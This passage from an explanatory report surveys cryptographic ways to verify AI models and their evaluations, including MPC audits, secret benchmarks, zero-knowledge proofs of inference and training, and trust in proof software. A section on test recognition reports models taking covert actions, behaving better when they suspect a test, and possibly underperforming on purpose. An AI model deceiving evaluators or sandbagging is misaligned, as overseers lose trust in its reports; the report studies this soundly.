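1. Each applicant splits the sensitive attribute into two random-looking shares and sends one to the bank and one to the regulator. The applicant's other details go to the regulator.
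2. The bank enters its model, the regulator enters the applicants' details, and both enter their shares.
3. The protocol reveals whether the model satisfies a fairness rule.
4. If it does, the protocol also computes a hash of the model, which the regulator keeps.

The rule compares the approval rates of two groups, a₁ and a₂:

> min(a₁/a₂, a₂/a₁) ≥ p/100

If the bank approves 40% of one group and 30% of the other, the smaller ratio is 0.75, so the model passes if p is 70 and fails if p is 80. The protocol checks a linear approximation of this rule, which is easier to compute on shares.

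The hash protects customers if the bank later switches to an unfair model. A customer refused a mortgage can ask the regulator to check the decision. The bank enters its model again, and the protocol confirms that the hash matches before computing what the certified model would have decided. The bank can still use another model, but a customer can expose the switch by challenging a decision on which the two models differ.

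On a laptop, the fairness check took 0.25 to 0.83 seconds for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people. Training a fair model under MPC took 1 to 111 minutes. These times exclude the time spent preparing random numbers beforehand. The models were tiny, with 7 to 62 input features and roughly one weight per feature. The protocol assumes that the bank and the regulator follow the rules and do not collude, since together they could reconstruct every applicant's secret.

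### Five ways to run a secret benchmark

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, applied MPC to the problem of keeping test questions out of training data. They built a platform on which a developer and the owner of a private benchmark can choose among five arrangements:

- The benchmark's owner sends the questions to the developer and trusts it not to train on them.
- The benchmark's owner runs the model, which requires access to the weights.
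- A third party receives both the model and the questions.
- Both sides send their data in encrypted form to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that hides the data it processes.
- The two sides run the test under MPC, each on its own computer.

The table compares the last three arrangements on H100 GPUs. The MPC version used SIGMA, a system based on function secret sharing, with a 24-gigabit-per-second connection between the two computers.

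| Model | Questions | Third party, per question | TEE, per question | MPC, per question | MPC data for the whole test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, a Hindi language model | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

For Llama 2 7B, MPC took about 230 times as long as an ordinary run by a third party, while the TEE added only about 1%. At this speed, MPC would take 17.6 hours to run the whole LAMBADA test, and the two computers would exchange about 39 GB for each question. That is slow but feasible for a benchmark that a developer runs once per model. However, LAMBADA only asks the model to fill in a missing word in a passage. A safety test with long answers would need hundreds of passes through the model for each question.

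Rajore and colleagues also considered how a developer could know that a secret benchmark is any good. The benchmark's owner commits to each question separately, and an auditor picks some at random for the owner to reveal. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 random ones all pass inspection is at most:

> 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

The owner could still show the auditor a good benchmark and use a bad one in the test. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that the owner publish a commitment to the benchmark and give a zero-knowledge proof that the test used the same questions.

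### Are these the real weights?

The developer could also swap in a different model, because MPC alone doesn't check that the weights entered are the ones the developer's customers use. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that ties the inputs of an audit to earlier commitments.

Arc gives each customer a receipt with every answer. The receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, the question and the answer, along with signatures from the parties involved. If the customer later requests an audit, the developer has to enter the model that matches the receipt, so it can't substitute a better model for the one that produced the answer.

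Kilbertus and colleagues enforce this by computing a hash of the weights under MPC. That works for a model with 62 weights, but hashing consists mostly of operations that are slow under MPC. For an image network with 3.9 million weights, the hash-based check took more than 30 hours for one prediction over a simulated long-distance connection.

Arc uses a polynomial commitment instead. Suppose the model has three weights, 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 101.

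1. The developer treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, g(B) = 3B + 5B² + 2B³, and commits to it when the model goes into service.
2. At the audit, the developer enters the weights as shares. It also picks a secret random number, say 90, commits to it and enters it as shares.
3. The parties then jointly choose a random point, say B = 4.
4. They use their shares to compute g(4) + 90. Since g(4) is 220, or 18 modulo 101, the result is 108, or 7. They reveal only the 7, which discloses nothing about the weights because the 90 is secret.
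5. The developer proves that the committed polynomial and the committed random number also give 7.

If the developer entered 1 as the last weight instead of 2, the shares would give 44, and the proof would fail. Because the parties pick the point at random from a very large field, switched weights have almost no chance of passing. The check is fast because the parties can compute g(4) on their shares without exchanging messages.

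The largest model in the experiments was a version of BERT with 85 million weights. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that training it for one pass over a small dataset under semi-honest MPC would take 5.4 days, and that Arc's checks would add 11 minutes, while hashing would add 1.1 days. Checking a single prediction took at least ten times as long as making it, but still only seconds or a few minutes. A customer's receipt was 720 bytes.

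Arc's audits can test whether small changes to an input would alter the decision, whether the model treats similar people alike, and which training examples or input features most influenced the decision. The published audits don't include a benchmark score, but the design allows other audit functions. If a party aborts an audit, the others can identify which one did, which security with abort doesn't guarantee.

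Arc still depends on proofs of inference when a company runs its model in the ordinary way, without MPC. The receipt then has to include a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the answer.

### How long one token takes

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, while keeping both the weights and the prompt secret. Generating one token took about five minutes. PUMA was roughly twice as fast as the earlier MPCFormer, largely because it uses approximations of softmax and GeLU that take less computation. Later the same year, SIGMA reduced the time per token to well under a minute by using GPUs and a dealer who prepares keys in advance.

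*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on secret data. The table gives its figures for four of the main designs, all of which assume that the parties follow the protocol.

| System | Model size | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Parties and equipment |
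|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7B | 164 s after the first token | 2.1 GB | Three servers, 20 Gbps local network |
| SIGMA (2023) | 7B to 13B | 23 to 38 s | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | Two parties with GPUs and a dealer, 9.4 Gbps local network |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7B | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Two parties without a helper, ordinary processors |
| NEXUS (2025) | 7B to 8B | 52 s in batches of 32, about 28 min alone | — | Client and server, homomorphic encryption on four A100 GPUs |

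SIGMA's times leave out making and delivering the keys. At 9.4 gigabits per second, 255 GB of keys would take about three and a half minutes to arrive, much longer than the calculation. BumbleBee is far slower, but its time covers the whole process and the two sides don't need a dealer. Two rival states that couldn't agree on a dealer would have to accept a speed closer to BumbleBee's.

Progress since SIGMA has been modest. In June 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on BERT and GPT-style models. It also exchanged 9% to 16% less data during the run, and its keys were 20% to 24% smaller. The same speedup on a 7-billion-weight model would reduce SIGMA's 23 seconds to between 15 and 19 seconds. FuseFSS normally treats the weights as public, but its method also works with secret weights.

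According to Das and colleagues, the largest conventional model anyone has run with full protection has 13 billion weights, a record SIGMA set in 2024. CryptoMoE handles a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but each token uses only about 2.8 billion of them. FLUTE reaches 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most researchers still test their systems on models the size of BERT.

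MPC is much faster for small models designed for it. The drug-screening system of Pentyala and colleagues won its category in a 2026 competition, averaging less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. But its weights and one of its two inputs were public. The researchers also designed the model to put the secret input through as few slow operations as possible.

Das and colleagues estimated the time and data needed for larger models by extrapolating from each system's published results. For each token from a model with 405 billion weights, a system like SIGMA would take about 384 seconds, exchange 188 GB and use up 4.9 TB of keys. A 300-token answer would then take 32 hours and about 1,500 TB of keys. A 405-billion-weight model is 31 times the size of the largest anyone has measured, so these projections indicate only the rough scale.

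Comparisons between the systems are also rough. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems for differences in the model, security assumptions, network and overheads counted, and found only one pair that was directly comparable. Fifty-five of the systems offer only semi-honest security, which assumes that the parties follow the protocol, and four protect against parties who break it. A test between parties who expect each other to cheat would therefore have more overhead than most published figures suggest.

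### Using secrecy to check which model ran

The hidden-token check in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, published in February 2026, has a weakness under MPC. The company running the model can't read the tokens, but it can tell their positions apart, so it could run the model on some of them and invent the results for the rest. If it skipped half of a 131-token input, it would still process all three hidden tokens about one time in eight.

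A second version closes this gap by marking every token. The user adds one of 100 secret patterns of noise to the whole question. After the run, a small trained program predicts the pattern from the output at each position. A company that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with at most a 1% chance of being right. In a test on a model with 1 billion weights, the program identified the pattern about 99% of the time, and the noise did not worsen the model's predictions.

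That accuracy may be too low for a strict check. If each of 128 tokens had an independent 1% chance of error, the user would wrongly reject an honest company's work 72% of the time:

> 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

A practical version would have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would give a dishonest company more room to cheat.

The researchers ran the second version on Llama 2 7B using SIGMA. One token took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for the proof system zkLLM, and 100 tokens took 38 minutes, compared with almost 10 hours for zkLLM. The paper describes this as roughly a 15-fold speed-up.

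MPC's advantage for long replies depends on the researchers' choice to generate a new zkLLM proof for each token, although one proof can cover a finished reply. If that single proof took about as long as a proof for one token, zkLLM would be faster than MPC for any reply longer than about 16 tokens.

The paper also reports almost the same speed over a slow connection of 305 megabits per second. But SIGMA exchanges 12 GB per token, which would take more than five minutes to send at that rate, so the reported times probably leave out much of this traffic.

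The comparison also predates FlashProve, which takes about nine seconds per request for a much larger model when requests are batched. Private inference's speed advantage over zkLLM is therefore no longer evidence that it can verify a model faster than a proof can.

The guarantee is also weaker, because it is statistical and fails if all the parties running the MPC protocol collude. Someone trustworthy has to calculate the correct outputs for the hidden tokens and train the program that recognises the noise. The method assumes public weights, so it mainly suits a customer who wants to check that a company ran a particular open model.

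### MPC and proofs on the same task

The table compares the two methods for one pass of Llama 2 7B over a short prompt. The times come from the February 2026 experiment, which used A100 GPUs.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 370 s with zkLLM | 22 s with SIGMA |
| Data sent | A proof of about 183 kB | About 12 GB, plus 255 GB of keys |
| Who has to be online | The developer | Both sides throughout |
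| Hidden from the evaluator | Weights | Weights |
| Hidden from the developer | Nothing | Questions |
| Can outsiders check the result later? | Yes, if the proof is non-interactive | Only by trusting the participants |

Zero-knowledge proofs used to be slower than MPC, but newer proof systems are faster. By Solberg's measure of proving time per weight and token, FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds on an H100. The MPC run of Llama 2 7B in *TRUCE*, also on H100s, works out at about 18 picoseconds, roughly 30 times as long. The MPC run also used two GPUs, and SIGMA's keys would add further overhead.

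The difference in data is larger. At the rate in *TRUCE*, the two sides would exchange about 39 TB for a 1,000-question test on Llama 2 7B. FlashProve's proofs for 1,000 much longer requests total 19 GB.

MPC also needs both sides to cooperate for the whole run. A fault on either computer can stop the test, and a slow connection delays every step. With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer can instead generate the proofs overnight on its own machines, and the evaluator can check them weeks later.

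Neither party to an MPC test can normally prove the score to anyone else. In *Blind Justice*, the regulator keeps the hash of the certified model, so the public has to trust the regulator when it says the model passed. Arc's receipts are signed by the servers that ran the computation, and outsiders can check the signatures, but they still have to trust that at least one of those servers was honest. If two states tested a model together, a third state would have to assume that they hadn't agreed on a false score.

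MPC is slow, but it can hide the questions from the developer, an advantage it keeps over faster proofs. This doesn't matter for a benchmark that the evaluator intends to publish anyway, but it could justify a test that takes days if the evaluator wants to reuse a set of secret questions.

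## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

Suppose the developer has proved that the model with commitment C refused 460 of the 500 dangerous requests in test D. Before concluding that the developer's product is safe, the institute would have to establish six more things:

1. The committed model is the one that customers use.
2. Customers use it with the same instructions, tools, filters and settings as in the test.
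3. The model had not learned the test questions in advance.
4. It behaved in the test as it normally does and did not perform below its ability.
5. The test measures the danger that the institute is worried about.
6. The developer has no other model that poses the same danger.

Cryptography helps a lot with the first of these and very little with the fifth. *zkLLMPoT* warns against treating its proofs as guarantees of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

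### Is it the model that customers use?

A commitment doesn't show which file is running on the company's servers. The published solution is to attach proofs to the replies that customers receive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, one use Anthropic has in mind is to let evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the company serves.

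The main limit is computation. At FlashProve's 70- to 95-fold overhead, proving 1% of all replies would nearly double the provider's GPU time. Customers would therefore have to rely on random checks, which catch frequent substitutions much better than rare ones.

The checks also cover only the people who ask for them. A company could serve the tested model to the public and a different one to its own staff or a single large client, and nobody would notice unless someone in those groups asked for a proof.

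### The same weights in a different setup

Even with identical weights, a model can behave differently in the test and in the product. The proof covers the test setup, including any instructions before each question and the rounding of the weights to integers. To extend the result to the product, the developer would have to fix the same details in the proofs it gives to customers. If it wants to keep its instructions secret, it would need to commit to them too.

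Random sampling is one difference that matters for safety. Suppose a model's most likely reply to a dangerous request is a refusal, but it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time when the software picks tokens at random. A test with randomness turned off would record a refusal every time. In the product, a user who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer:

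> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Safety filters are often separate from the model, in which case a commitment to the model's weights doesn't cover them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to bypass a model's safety training. American and British government testers examined several versions of these filters, and a score from a test with one version doesn't apply to the next. The developer could also commit to the filter and prove its outputs, but it would have to repeat the test after each update.

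Further training is easier to detect because it changes the weights, so the new model no longer matches the commitment. However, the old score is then little evidence of how the new model would perform. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which extra training on specialist text lowered a model's loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from 1.19 to 1.63. That rise is roughly equivalent to the typical probability of a correct token falling from 30% to 20%. Training unrelated to safety could change a safety score in the same way.

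### Had the model seen the questions?

South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model specifically for the benchmarks and then serve that same model to every customer. Every proof would be valid, but the score would be misleading.

Leaked questions can have the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question, but 100 of the 500 in the test were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will get those 100 right and about 280 of the other 400, for a score of 76%. The developer can prove the 76% score, but not that the model would do as well on new questions.

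Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the public ones, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every model size. The most capable models showed little sign of it. Trask and colleagues cite more recent evidence of leaks, which suggests that the problem persists.

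The usual remedy is for the auditor to choose fresh questions after the developer has committed to the weights, as in *zkLLMPoT*. South and colleagues also suggest that a regulator or company could keep a test off the internet and use it as a "gold standard".

Both remedies use up questions. In a standard proof, the developer sees every question it has to answer and can train its next model on them. If an institute has a pool of 10,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each audit, the developer will have seen about 40% of the pool after ten audits:

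> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

MPC can keep the questions secret, but it is still too slow for long tests on large models. New questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a change in the score could come from the questions instead of the model.

### Did the model recognise the test?

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by asking them whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use.

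The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests in which the model works as an agent than tests in the form of a chat.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models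 took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. The low rate may therefore be partly due to the models recognising that they were being tested.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot correct for a model that deliberately gives wrong answers, or for a developer who has trained the model to do badly on certain subjects. The proof shows that the model produced an answer, and that is just as easy to prove when the answer is deliberately wrong as when it is honest.

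Proofs of served replies offer a partial remedy. An evaluator could challenge past replies to score a random sample of ordinary conversations, which contained no cues that they were tests. This would work for common behaviour, such as giving false information. It would be much less useful for rare dangers, because few customers ask for help with a biological weapon. The evaluator would also need permission to read the conversations.

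### Why a pass proves more for some claims than for others

A developer may want to prove that a model can do something, such as diagnose a disease with at least 90% accuracy. If the model gets 920 out of 1,000 fresh cases right, the institute can be about 95% confident that its accuracy on such cases is at least 90%. The developer wants the model to perform as well as possible, and the model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. The main way to inflate the score is to learn the answers in advance, and choosing the questions after the commitment largely prevents that.

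A claim that a model lacks an ability is much harder to support. If a model gets only 3% of questions about dangerous viruses right, it may not know the answers. It may also have had poor instructions, had no access to a search engine, or performed below its ability. A skilled user could later find a better way to ask. Here the developer benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to look for the setup that shows the model's full ability.

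The numbers are also less reassuring when the claim is that a model never does something. Suppose a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a random sample. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. The institute can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow almost 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the sample, but people who want dangerous help will keep changing their wording until something works.

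A proved score is therefore best understood as evidence of the minimum a model can do. It can also disprove a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because one verified dangerous answer shows that the ability exists. But an honest developer cannot prove in the same way that no such answer exists.

### Does the test measure the danger?

Even a fair test of a model performing at its full ability may measure the wrong thing. The most common way to look for dangerous behaviour is red-teaming, in which people write prompts to draw out harmful replies. University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* points out that a set of prompts chosen by experts cannot capture the full range of possible outcomes. Many tests also use single prompts, while real users hold conversations. Someone could ask for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking parts, and a model that refuses the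 whole request might answer each part.

More computing power for proofs would not solve this. South and colleagues say that a proved evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. Their system does allow new tests later. If users suspect that a deployed model treats one group of people badly, a civil liberties organisation could ask for a proof of the same model's results on a new dataset. That proof would take as much work as the original, and someone would have to think of the problem first.

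Developers' safety policies treat test results as one part of a larger argument. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Besides testing for severe risks, the companies promise measures such as information security, safeguards on deployed models and accountability. Proving a test score does not show that a company has kept these other promises. A model that would be dangerous without safeguards might be safe enough with them, but only while thieves cannot copy the weights and run the model without them.

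Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, agrees with the decision to release it but argues that the company's process is breaking down and is not on track to reach the right answer reliably for the next major version. This disagreement about judgement would remain even if Anthropic had proved every number in the report.

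### Proving how a model was trained

Some of these gaps would narrow if a developer could prove how it trained the model. An auditor could then look for leaked questions in the training data, or for a training phase that taught the model to hide an ability.

*zkLLMPoT* proves only the finished model's score, although its full title calls it a proof of training. It leaves out the training data and method because proving each training step takes too long, as ZkAudit's figures for a small image network show. For large models, Baker and colleagues estimated that such proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

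Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose checking random parts of a run instead:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, its starting weights and the training data.
2. At every training step, the chips calculate hashes of six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the developer publishes them.
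3. Devices owned by the auditor sit on the cables between the computers and hash the messages that pass. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
4. The auditor picks a step and some values at random. The developer reloads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the calculation, and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones.

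The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed, not an integer version. This rules out Freivalds' check for matrix products, because rounding can make its two sides differ even when the developer is honest. The auditor therefore samples individual entries. If the developer has altered 1% of the entries in a matrix, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is:

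> 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Smaller changes are much harder to catch. If only 0.01% of the entries are wrong, the same number of samples will miss them about 63% of the time.

The developer could also commit to rules before training starts, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. For a computation limit, each proof adds the latest step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. This would suit laws such as the EU AI Act, which applies extra duties to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations but relies on developers to report how many they used.

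Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run on a conventional model with 405 billion weights. Most of that cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce a step exactly. Their figures imply that proving a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, much longer than running it, so an auditor could check only a small fraction of the steps in full.

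Nobody has built the system yet. The researchers think a working prototype would take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. Hardware faults would also be a problem, because a large run may have 100 to 1,000 random errors, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

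The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres. This seriously limits its use for safety claims, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after the main training run, often with reinforcement learning.

Proofs about the training data would also be a weak check for leaked test questions. The developer could use a random sample to prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data. That works for material that makes up a sizeable share. But if 1,000 test questions were scattered among a billion documents, a sample of 10,000 documents would have only about a 1% chance of including one. An auditor could use ZkAudit to ask about a particular item in the training data, but a search for exact copies would miss reworded questions.

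Proofs of later training are closer to practical use. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights, so a thousand steps would take almost three days. An evaluator who suspected a hidden ability could ask the developer to fine-tune the model on the relevant tasks and prove it had done so before a second test. A low score on that test would be better evidence that the ability is absent, though different training might still bring it out.

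### Models that nobody declared

None of these proofs reveals a model that the developer never committed to. This may not matter to a customer asking about one product, but it matters a great deal to a state that has agreed not to build certain models, because its rival could submit a harmless model for testing and train a dangerous one elsewhere.

One proposed remedy is for a company to prove that its declared chips were busy answering customers' questions with approved models, and so had little time left for secret training. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with agreements to slow AI development.

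However, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof of correct inference does not establish how much computation a model actually uses. Inspectors would therefore need separate evidence of how busy the chips had been, such as measurements of their power use. They would also need a way to find chips that the company or state had not declared.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in checking only that monitored chips run approved models. These checks could support a coordinated pause in training if other measures account for undeclared computation. Lui warns against relying on them alone. Checking the training itself is probably harder, but it would let states agree to limit training without stopping it entirely. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers at the University of Birmingham and the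 General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Peigné-Lefebvre works, have discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run used.

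## Can two rivals trust the same proof software?

All of these proofs depend on software, and neither of two rival states will want to rely on programs that the other wrote. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with measuring equipment, for which Glaser and colleagues describe two requirements:

- **Certification:** before the host agrees to use the equipment, it satisfies itself that nothing secret will leak.
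- **Authentication:** at the start of every inspection, the inspector makes sure that the equipment works as designed and that the results are genuine. This applies even if the two sides built it together, because it usually stays with the host between inspections.

An information barrier has to meet both sides' requirements in a single device, because that device handles the secret and displays the result. A zero-knowledge proof splits the work between two programs. The prover runs on the host's computer and handles the weights, while the verifier runs on the inspector's computer and handles only the proof. Most parts of the system therefore have to satisfy mainly one side.

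| Part | What the host must check | What the inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Prover code | It leaks nothing about the weights | Nothing |
| Verifier code | Nothing, if it runs only on the inspector's computer | It rejects false proofs |
| Circuit | It makes only the agreed values public | It leaves the prover no freedom to cheat |
| Setup parameters, if any | They don't weaken the secrecy | Nobody kept the secret behind them |
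| Random numbers | The masks are unpredictable and never reused | The prover can't predict or control the challenges |

The two states can each write their own proof software, as long as they agree on the circuit, the parameters and the format of the proof.

### What a faulty prover can and can't do

A faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, except with the tiny probability that soundness allows. Soundness covers every possible prover, including one written to cheat, so a bug is no more dangerous to the inspector than a deliberate attack, and the inspector never has to see the prover's code.

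For the host, the risk is that a faulty prover can leak the weights. Suppose a prover hides a weight w by sending m + c·w modulo 101, where m is a random mask and c is the verifier's challenge. If w is 7, m is 60 and c is 2, it sends 74. If a bug makes it reuse the same mask when c is 5, it sends 95. The two results differ by 21 and the challenges differ by 3, so the inspector can divide to find that w is 7. Both proofs would still pass, so the verifier's approval doesn't show that a proof was safe to send.

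A rival who supplied the prover could also deliberately build in a leak. Encrypted data looks random, as masks do, so the software could replace some masks with encrypted pieces of the weights that only the rival can read. If 1% of each FlashProve proof carried stolen data, about 1.2 million proofs could carry all 232 GB of Llama 4 Maverick's weights, and one commitment allows 16.5 million proofs. A host should therefore write its own prover or study every line of one whose code is public.

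### When a circuit leaves something out

Authentication depends heavily on the circuit. A single missing range check, as in the earlier example of a rounded division, lets the prover choose a wrong result. Surveys of flaws in deployed proof systems have found that missing constraints are the most common circuit mistake. Axiom, which develops proof software, explains that a circuit with a missing constraint lets a dishonest prover certify a computation that never took place.

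Zcash is a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private. On May 29, 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby found a flaw in the circuit for Orchard, one of Zcash's private payment pools. The flaw could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins without anyone noticing (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*).

According to the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit lacked a copy constraint, an equation that forces two places in the circuit to hold the same number. A prover could therefore put different numbers in two places that should have matched. In a language model's circuit, a similar gap between two layers would let a developer run the second layer on any input.

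BlockSec (2026) reports that the flaw survived for more than four years and several audits. Hornby found it with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Zcash's developers had fixed it by June 2. Because payments in Orchard are private, no cryptographic method can show whether anyone exploited it before the fix. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* reports that Shielded Labs, which published the disclosure, isn't overly concerned, since leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years. That argument would reassure a rival state less, because an intelligence agency could look for such flaws full time and keep its findings secret.

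A flawed circuit would cast the same doubt on old test scores, but the developer can prove a score again with a corrected circuit if it has kept the committed weights and the texts from the test. An agreement could require the developer to keep both.

The two sides also can't fully rely on a joint review of the circuit, because each has a reason to stay silent about flaws it could exploit. The host could use a missing constraint to cheat, and the inspector could use a leak to learn about the weights. Each side therefore needs its own experts to look for flaws that would help the other.

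### Setup parameters and random challenges

Some elliptic-curve systems need a trusted setup, and anyone who keeps the secret number behind it can forge proofs. A setup can also fail even when everyone follows the instructions. In 2018 the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found that the procedure for Zcash's original setup, which came from an academic paper, produced extra values that it should not have. Anyone who had those values could have forged proofs, even though the participants had destroyed their secrets. FlashProve and Sable avoid this risk because they have no trusted setup.

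Like Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, they do depend on the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with a hash. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this step can fail for a standard type of proof system built on sum-checks, whichever hash function it uses. A prover who chooses the computation can design one for which the verifier accepts a false result. The proposed repairs mostly prevent the computation from including the hash function itself, either by limiting what the circuit can do or by choosing a hash too complex for it to compute.

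This attack doesn't directly apply to a test of a language model, because the two sides agree on the circuit in advance. But the host still chooses the weights, which partly determine what the model computes. A cautious inspector would want an argument that no choice of weights could have the same effect as the attack.

Two states already in contact could drop the hashing step and have the inspector send the challenges. This solves the inspector's problem but may expose the host's information. Some systems are zero-knowledge only against an honest verifier, who picks challenges at random, and a dishonest inspector might pick challenges that extract information.

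*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal checked VEIL, a method that adds zero-knowledge to hash-based proof systems for about 3% more proving work. VEIL's thirty-page security argument had not yet been peer reviewed, so Dalal had Claude write out the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The exercise showed that VEIL's zero-knowledge was statistical and held against an honest verifier, a weaker guarantee than the perfect zero-knowledge originally claimed. A similar method could be useful for Sable, a hash-based system that lacks zero-knowledge, but Sable's host would need to know exactly which guarantee it was getting.

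The standard way to protect both sides is to choose each challenge together. Suppose the host commits to the number 31, the inspector announces 85, and the host then reveals the 31. They add the two numbers modulo 101 and use 15 as the challenge. The host couldn't change its number after seeing the inspector's, and the inspector couldn't see the host's number before choosing. However, other states can't check the proof later unless they trust that the two sides didn't agree on the numbers beforehand.

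### What FlashProve's developers proved

Claude also helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team wrote the key security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. This precaution would matter even more if FlashProve were used to check Claude's own test scores.

The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge, so they address both authentication and certification. Pogorelec describes three programs in the public code:

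- The prover has no formal proof behind it, so people have to audit it in the ordinary way.
- The reference verifier is written in Lean and runs slowly. The team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.
- The fast verifier is written in C++ for everyday use. It gave the same answer as the reference verifier on every test proof.

The agreement between the two verifiers offers some reassurance, but a test can include only the forgeries somebody thought to try. An inspector who doubted the C++ program could also run the slow verifier, at least on the proofs that would decide the outcome.

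Anthropic also warns that it does not guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read the definitions to see whether they describe the intended system. The code comes with an interactive visualizer to help with this.

### When the theorem is true but the software is wrong

A bug in another proof system shows how such a gap can arise. SP1 Hypercube proves that a program ran correctly on a standard type of processor called RISC-V. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the system's entire core in Lean, covering 62 kinds of instruction. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) reports that the software later failed two of the 64 tests in a standard RISC-V suite. One failure was due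 to an instruction SP1 had never included, but the other involved an instruction on the verified list.

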